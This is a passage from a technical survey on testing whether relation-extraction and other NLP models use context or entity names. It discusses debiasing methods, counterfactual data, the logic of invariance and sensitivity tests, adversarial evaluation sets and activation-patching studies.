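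2. The method draws a random vector $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution.
3. It blends $z$ with the original embedding and passes the result to the language model.

The blend is

$$x' = x(1-M) + xM(1-\beta) + zM\beta$$

$M$ is 1 for tokens in the two names and 0 for all others, so the context does not change. Mensah and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. If one component of the embedding for "Ed" is 0.8 and the random draw is 0.2, the language model receives 0.5.

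The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the classification loss, which rewards keeping whatever helps to identify the relation. The other term pulls every name toward the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If every name had that distribution, $z$ would carry no information about which name was in the sentence. The weight $\alpha$ depends on the ratio of the two losses and keeps them in balance. The technique is called a *variational information bottleneck* because the second term sets an upper limit on the information that can pass through $z$. It does not limit the information in the blend, which still includes half of the original embedding.

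The table shows LUKE's F1 with the original names and with new ones. "Similar names" is the method that Wang, Mo and colleagues based on their causal view of entity bias.

| Method | TACRED | REFinD (finance) | BioRED (biomedicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.1 → 63.8 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 56.9 → 51.8 |
| Masked names | 63.6 → 61.7 | 71.4 → 71.4 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| Substituted names | 66.6 → 60.3 | 74.3 → 72.9 | 56.2 → 46.7 |
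| Similar names | 68.6 → 64.8 | 74.5 → 73.8 | 58.3 → 53.4 |
| Compressed names | 70.4 → 66.5 | 75.4 → 74.8 | 61.2 → 58.7 |

Compression gained 2.7 points on TACRED with new names, 1.4 on REFinD and 6.9 on BioRED. The gain on REFinD could be due to chance, since the scores of the three training runs had a standard deviation of 1.5. With RoBERTa, the gains were 5.7, 1.7 and 4.6 points, but the similar-names method did about as well as compression on TACRED and BioRED.

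When the names are masked, a model should score the same whichever names the sentence contains, as it did on REFinD, but on BioRED it lost 13 points. The two versions of the BioRED test set must differ in something the masks don't cover, perhaps other mentions of the same entities. Some of the ordinary model's loss on BioRED could have the same cause.

Training on substituted names made LUKE slightly worse on new names, whereas MixDebias, which also substitutes names, helped a lot. MixDebias keeps the original sentence alongside the edited copy and compares the model's predictions on the two. LUKE also had more room to improve on the test used for MixDebias, where it started at 44.4, than on this one, where it started at 63.8.

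Mensah and colleagues interpret a low variance $\sigma^2$ as a sign that the model relies on the name, and a high variance as a sign that it relies on context. But the variance can't show whether a particular prediction used the context, because the small network calculates it from the name's embedding before the language model processes the sentence. "Microsoft" would get the same variance whether or not the sentence states the relation.

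### Benefits of label-changing edits

Kaushik and colleagues also intended the film reviews rewritten by their crowd workers as training data. Simple models trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers reversed each review's verdict but usually kept such words, so in the combined data these words appear about equally often with both labels, and relying on them doesn't help a model predict the label.

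The table compares BERT's accuracy after training on equal numbers of reviews.

| Test data | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 original and 1,700 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the most convincing, because nobody had edited those texts, so a model couldn't do well on them by learning the editors' habits. Kaushik and colleagues had less success with NLI. BERT scored 73.5% on the original SNLI test after training on 8,300 original and edited examples, compared with 77.8% after training on the same number of unedited ones.

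### Why the benefits often don't transfer

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same NLI edits and tested it on MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Adding the edits to the 1,700 examples they came from helped, but RoBERTa did no better than when it was trained on 8,300 unedited examples. A small edit leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the unedited set. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggests, there is little reason to collect edits for training. Huang and colleagues still consider edited examples useful for testing.

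Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on edited examples can do harm. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The label changes with the verb, while "two" occurs with both labels. A model trained on many such pairs learns to use the verb and ignore the number, so it may wrongly predict that the premise entails "the three children are eating". Joshi and He show mathematically, for a simple linear model, that a relevant feature looks irrelevant if editors never change it. When the edits miss too many relevant features, the model does worse than it would with no edits.

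They found the same pattern when they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set in the table has 1,400 examples, and the columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

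Training on either type of edit improved accuracy on that type and lowered it on the other two. A relation classifier trained only on edits like changing "founded" to "sued" might similarly ignore "never" in "Ed never founded Acme".

Adding more types of edit without adding more examples improved accuracy on MNLI. With all types included, the edits helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. The edits also helped weaker models more. In one comparison, they raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa had already learned in pre-training to use most of the features the edits reveal.

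The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut in SNLI, the association between words like "not" and contradictions. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited training data to 49.6% with edits. Huang and colleagues also found a drop on this test.

### Edits written by language models

Software can make edits more varied and cheaper. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites that change more of the text. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on edits made by people. This fits the explanation that small edits offer too little variety.

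Training on edited examples has helped relation extraction less than some other tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's edits raised small models' accuracy on sentiment by about 11 points but lowered their F1 on TACRED by about 4 points. The edits also helped on SemEval. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) finds that edits by newer language models generally made topic classifiers more robust in several languages.

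Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a much larger dataset of 99,094 questions for training language models to follow a passage instead of their memory. Each question comes with a passage in which software replaced the answer with another name, date or number. The automatic quality checks don't test whether the edited passage still makes sense. One passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Every edited passage contains the expected answer, so they can't teach a model to notice when a passage doesn't answer the question. Training on them could also make a model more likely to accept false statements, which GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini already did when given one-sentence documents.

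## What a failed or passed test shows about reasoning

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of a set of sentences correctly but only 60% of the same sentences with other names. It is tempting to conclude that it recognises names and can't reason about what a sentence states. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The new names caused the lower score, and no other effect of the edit did.
2. The model had no good reason to use the old names.
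3. It used the names instead of the context.
4. It is unable to work out the relation from the context.

The two scores directly support only the first of these, and only if the edited sentences keep their correct labels.

### Why a score can fall

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) took a lower score as direct evidence of how BERT answers questions. They fine-tuned BERT on questions about short passages, then added the words of the question and the wrong options, in random order, to the end of each test passage. On one dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0%. They argued that a model that fully understood the passage wouldn't be fooled, so a fooled model must rely heavily on patterns such as matching keywords.

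The fall could also be a reaction to unreadable text, which BERT had not seen in fine-tuning. But on another dataset, where each question has two options, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 36.2%. If the unreadable text had only made BERT guess, it would have scored about 50%, so the keywords must have drawn it towards the wrong option. This still doesn't show that BERT used only keywords on normal passages. An edit can also make a question easier. When Si, Wang and colleagues added the words of the correct answer to each wrong option and scrambled the result, accuracy on a third dataset rose from 62.8% to 76.1%, probably because BERT could reject the scrambled options.

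Name replacement has similar rival explanations, and most of them are easy to check.

| Other reason for a lower score | Check |
|---|---|
| The edited sentence is odd or the new names are rare | Make equally odd edits elsewhere, and compare common with rare new names |
| The model answers "no relation" when unsure | Count how many of the new errors are "no relation" |
| The old names were legitimate evidence | Ask people to label the sentence with the old and the new names |
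| The edit changed the correct label | Ask people who haven't seen the original |

On the renamed documents of Meng and colleagues, recall fell a lot but precision hardly fell, which fits the second explanation. A model that behaves this way may still use the context.

Names can be legitimate evidence for a relation. "Gates's Microsoft" could refer to a company that Gates founded or one where he works, and a reader who knows who Gates is will choose "founder". The same reader can't tell which relation "Ed's Acme" expresses. A model that changes its answer when the names are replaced in this way is behaving sensibly, but a name-replacement test would count the change as an error.

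Results for prompted models also depend on how the question is worded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. With the same false statement, Qwen3-14B's share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence completion beginning with "Of course". A test that used only one of these prompts would have suggested that the model relies mainly on memory or mainly on the text, depending on the prompt.

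### Why pairs matter

Separate scores for originals and edited copies also leave open which answers changed. Both of these models score 80% on the originals and 60% on the copies:

| Out of 100 pairs | Both right | Only original right | Only copy right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Model A lost 20 correct answers and gained none. Model B went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 60 of the 100 pairs, so it is far less stable. In general, if a model gets a share $a$ of the originals and a share $b$ of the copies right, the share $s$ of pairs with both right lies in the range

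$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le s \le \min(a, b)$$

For 80% and 60%, this gives 40% to 60%. The lower limit follows from the errors: 20% of the originals and 40% of the copies are wrong, so errors can affect at most 60% of the pairs. (The formula needs accuracies. It doesn't work for F1, which isn't a share of examples.)

The significance of getting both examples in a pair right depends on the edit. After a context edit, a model that ignores the edited words can't get both right, so scores of 80% on the original examples and 60% on the edited ones would prove that the model correctly changed its answer in at least 40% of the pairs. After name replacement, the same scores wouldn't prove that the model used the context, since entity types alone could be enough to get the answers right.

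A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a test should include some pairs of identical sentences.

### What a pass rules out

A model that passes a name-replacement test may still rely on the event-plus-type heuristic. Passing a test of false statements can mean even less. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, small models rarely named a book's true author after reading a statement that named the wrong author. For several of them, this isn't evidence of careful use of the context, because they couldn't name a single author correctly without the false statement either and so had no remembered answer to set aside.

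An almost perfect score can hide a failure too. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil") and asks whether a statement follows ("Alice is evil"). The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, and a puzzle takes at most six steps. They first proved that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle.

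They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles generated in two ways. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answers. The label-first method decides which statements are true, then picks facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but each produces some kinds more often than others. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps.

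| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The laws of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that followed them would do equally well on both. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. The model scored at least 95.6% on the mixture at every depth, but 55.2% on six-step puzzles generated by a slightly changed version of the label-first method.

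Zhang, Li and colleagues traced part of the failure to a cue that no annotator had introduced. When a puzzle has more rules, more statements can be proved. Among rule-first puzzles with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in most puzzles, accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But there are many such cues, and removing several at once requires generating many more puzzles. For one combination of three cues, they would have needed at least 55.6 times as many.

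"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" concludes that BERT had not learned to reason. BERT clearly hadn't learned the general method, and the hand-built version shows that its size was not the obstacle. But the conclusion is too broad for the model trained on rule-first puzzles. That model scored at least 96% on label-first puzzles of up to three steps, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short chains and fails on long ones. This explanation doesn't fit the model trained on label-first puzzles, which was close to guessing after two steps.

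The same doubt applies to the classifiers retrained on half of CRE, since the half used for testing came from the same selection procedure.

### The case for strong conclusions

A person's fame doesn't affect whether a sentence says they founded a company, so a model that performs the task should give the same answer for any names that fit the sentence. If its answer changes, it must be computing something else, even if it scores well on a benchmark. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls tests based on this argument *invariance tests*. It pairs them with *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should alter the label. Name replacement is an invariance test, and a label-changing context edit is a sensitivity test.

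Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often it appears in each kind of review, not how to understand a review. They call tasks in which no feature is informative on its own *competency problems*.

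They also show how easily a dataset departs from this ideal. Suppose "amazing" were equally common in positive and negative reviews, but whoever collects the data discards a share $r$ of the negative reviews that contain it. Among the remaining reviews with "amazing", the share of positive ones is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Suppose a collector has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews that contain a given word. If the collector discards half of the negative ones, two thirds of the remaining reviews are positive, and collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change that share. TACRED's annotation had a similar effect on words like "born", because it left out most unrelated pairs in sentences containing them.

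To find such words, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ of one label among $n$ examples containing a word with the share $p_0$ expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With two labels, $p_0$ is 0.5. If 55% of the examples containing a word have the same label, $z$ is 1 for 100 examples, which could easily be chance, but 10 for 10,000 examples, which is very unlikely to be chance. Larger datasets therefore have more detectable cues, including weak ones. SNLI has a very large number of them, including ordinary words like "for" and "there".

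They then gave fine-tuned models single words as input to check whether the models had picked up these cues. For an ALBERT model trained on SNLI, the probability of a label was on average 8 to 15 points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for weakly associated words. For a RoBERTa model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. A single word is an unusual input, so, as with masked text, these results may not reflect how the models treat the same words in a full sentence.

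### Which changes are irrelevant

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a correlation between a word and a label isn't always a fault. If most reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. A model should ignore the correlation with "pizza", which would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it has to use the one with "amazing" because that word expresses the reviewer's opinion.

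A word can also affect the verdict without predicting it on its own. In a dataset where "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word predicts the verdict, but swapping "is" for "isn't" or "delicious" for "disappointing" reverses it. Word counts therefore can't settle which features a model should ignore, and Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide.

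*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that language is full of features that the label depends on, though not on them alone. It is wrong to require that such a feature be uninformative or that the prediction stay the same when it changes. In relation classification, the word "founded" and the entity types are such features, so a model can't be faulted for changing its answer when an edit replaces a city with a company.

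This narrows the strong argument but doesn't defeat it. If people agree that a sentence states the relation for any pair of names, a model that changes its answer when the names change has made an error, and many such errors are good evidence that it depends on names. They don't show that it ignores the context entirely, because a model can use the context and still misread some sentences.

### Performance and competence

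In psychology, *competence* is what a person or animal knows or can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. For example, babies stare for longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, so they evidently expect objects to fall. When they drop their toys as if they didn't know this, it is evidently for other reasons, such as poor motor control.

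A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but their vocal tract could be the reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the ability.

Firestone mainly discusses image recognition, but the same question applies to text. Would the model succeed if the test removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested? For Llama-2, which scored low on conflicting sentences, the obstacle could have been a tendency to answer "no relation". For the classifiers tested on CRE, retraining showed that the obstacle was largely the training data. However, retraining is less conclusive than the babies' puppet show because it can create the ability it is meant to reveal.

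Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer and, separately, how long each river is. Rankings based on the numbers the models gave were more accurate than their direct answers. The models often answered incorrectly despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.

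The order of the names was part of the reason. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer came in the position the model favoured. Models also tended to choose the more popular item. Popular rivers, for example, are longer on average, so a model that followed popularity could have looked knowledgeable. To prevent this, the researchers built a test set in which popularity, order, word associations and the model's own numbers each pointed to the correct answer half the time, in every combination.

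Larger models relied on their numbers more, especially when the numbers were accurate, and all the models did so more consistently when they reasoned in writing before answering. A test that allows only a quick answer may therefore miss an ability that the same model shows when it can reason first. The quick-answer result is still the relevant one for someone who runs a model on millions of sentences without written reasoning.

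### Old failures and current models

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns against a different mistake, presenting the failures of old or weak models as limits of the best ones. Its main example is Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. In the original 2017 study, the best system had an F1 of 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on the harder of two adversarial versions. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 and 69. Yet later papers cited the 2017 result as evidence about current deep learning systems.

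Delays in research make this mistake easy to make. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pre-trained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half covered only BERT. A reader who compares the successes of new models with the published weaknesses of old ones will underestimate the new ones. For instance, BERT's failure on the mirrored warrants would be a poor guide to language models in general, since RoBERTa-large later did far better.

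Bowman thinks such claims do practical harm. A company that sees a system work well for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underestimating models also leaves society less prepared for the effects of better ones. He considers hype a serious problem too, and argues that more careful evaluation would reduce both hype and underestimation.

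His advice applies to most of the evidence on relation extraction, which comes from BERT, RoBERTa, LUKE and models of similar age. The results are good evidence about those models and the datasets, but weak evidence about GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were trained on far more text and did well on a simple test of following a document.

### Whether adversarial sets compare models fairly

Bowman also worries about test sets made up of one model's errors. If a test includes only examples that a model got wrong, that model scores zero whatever its ability, and similar models will do badly too. In tasks where careful annotators disagree, one could even build a test this way that a careful person would fail.

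Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They used a method called AFLite, which removes easy examples from a dataset:

1. It takes the internal representations of the examples from a partly trained model, the adversary.
2. It trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these representations.
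3. It removes the examples that most of the simple classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

One study filtered four test sets using each of 18 models as the adversary, then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. Stronger adversaries left harder examples. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%.

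The filtered sets were much less useful for comparing models. On MNLI, the scores fell within about ten points of each other, and the ranking changed with the adversary. A model nearly always dropped several places when the adversary was based on the same pre-trained model. The filter also favoured examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on questions with debatable answers.

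Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in a dataset for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model, RoBERTa-large. In the last two rounds, most models scored at chance, while RoBERTa-large scored well below it. Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial sets worthwhile, but recommend testing many models and not judging difficulty by the score of the model the examples were meant to fool. SpanBERT's score on CRE is the clearest example of this bias in relation extraction. The mirrored warrants avoid it because Niven and Kao created the copies by a fixed rule, without using any model.

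### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer inside the model. As it processes text, a language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

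In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used this method to study how models choose between a text and their own knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contained a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. Patching suggested that the instruction takes effect in a group of middle layers. In the last of these layers, they found a single direction that controls whether the model uses the text or its own knowledge. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activation along this direction to a high or a low value.

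A question counted as correct only if the model gave the text's answer at one setting of the knob and its own answer at the other. The fine-tuned model got 83% of the questions right with the knob, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same knob also worked in the version of Llama without this fine-tuning, which got 73% right with the knob and far fewer with written instructions. A model can therefore fail to follow an instruction even when it has the means to follow it, which is the kind of gap between performance and competence that interests Firestone.

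Changing a model's answer by adjusting a direction in its activations doesn't prove that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by swapping only values that occur naturally. Their prompts made the same false claim with more or less authority. One stated that grass is "definitely purple", and another reported an unverified rumour that it is purple. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer about 90% of the time after the first kind of prompt and 14% after the second.

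To find a direction for authority, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction couldn't simply encode a choice between two answers. If $h$ is the activation in one prompt, $s$ is the direction and $z$ is the position of $h$ along it, the swap is

$$h' = h + (z_{\text{other}} - z)\, s$$

Here $z_{\text{other}}$ is the position in the matching prompt with the opposite authority. The rest of the activation stays the same. They made this swap at eight layers, both ways, and added up the two changes in how often the model followed the claim. The total was 68% of the original difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

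These percentages add up two swaps, so a direction that carried the whole effect of authority would score 200%. On average, a single swap moved Qwen's answers about a third of the way and OLMo's about 15% of the way. Authority along this direction is one cause of the models' choice, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the activations.

Shih and colleagues also found that a model can contain information that has little influence on its answers. In questions about states and countries, a direction learned from one topic distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other, but swapping values along it hardly changed the answers. A researcher who checked only whether the activations contain the information would have wrongly concluded that it strongly influenced the answers. The difference from the colour questions is smaller than it seems, because the swaps here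 changed one layer at a time.

Interventions need controls as much as edited sentences do. Swapping values along a second direction as well roughly doubled the effect in Qwen. But directions built from randomly shuffled authority labels produced an effect at least as large in all 99 attempts, so the increase isn't evidence that the second direction represents authority.

Neither study covers relation classification. An equivalent experiment could use the sentences "Ed founded Acme and sued Globex" and "Ed sued Acme and founded Globex". If a model connects each verb with its object, some of its activations should carry this connection. Copying those activations from one sentence to the other should change the model's answer about Ed and Acme, but copying activations that carry only the names should not.

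### What a convincing test would combine

Those two sentences would also be a good basis for a behavioural test. Each could appear once with names that suggest a founder, such as Jobs and Apple, and once with unfamiliar names. A model would get credit only if it answered all four versions correctly. A model that scored 90% on each version could still fail as many as 40% of the sets of four, so the test should report the share of sets in which all four answers are correct.

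The test would also need other sentence structures, because a model could pass these examples by choosing the first company after "founded". In "Globex, which Ed founded, sued Acme", that rule gives the wrong answer, Acme. If researchers retrain a model on some edited sentences, they should use structures like this one only in the test.

Some edits should change the correct label and others should keep it the same, because otherwise the edit itself becomes a cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show, under simplified assumptions, that edits remove the link between single words and labels if they change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the typical word appeared with a changed label 43% of the time, and nearly all the word cues disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the verdict, the word cues were as strong as before.

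People who haven't seen the originals should label all versions, and their accuracy should be the target for the models. Prompted models should get several wordings of the question, a clear instruction to go by the text, and a chance to reason in writing. The test should include current models, and no tested model should have been used to select the sentences. Researchers could then swap activations on the same sentences to check whether the connection between verb and object determines the answer. No published test of relation extraction appears to combine all these steps, although separate studies have carried out most of them.
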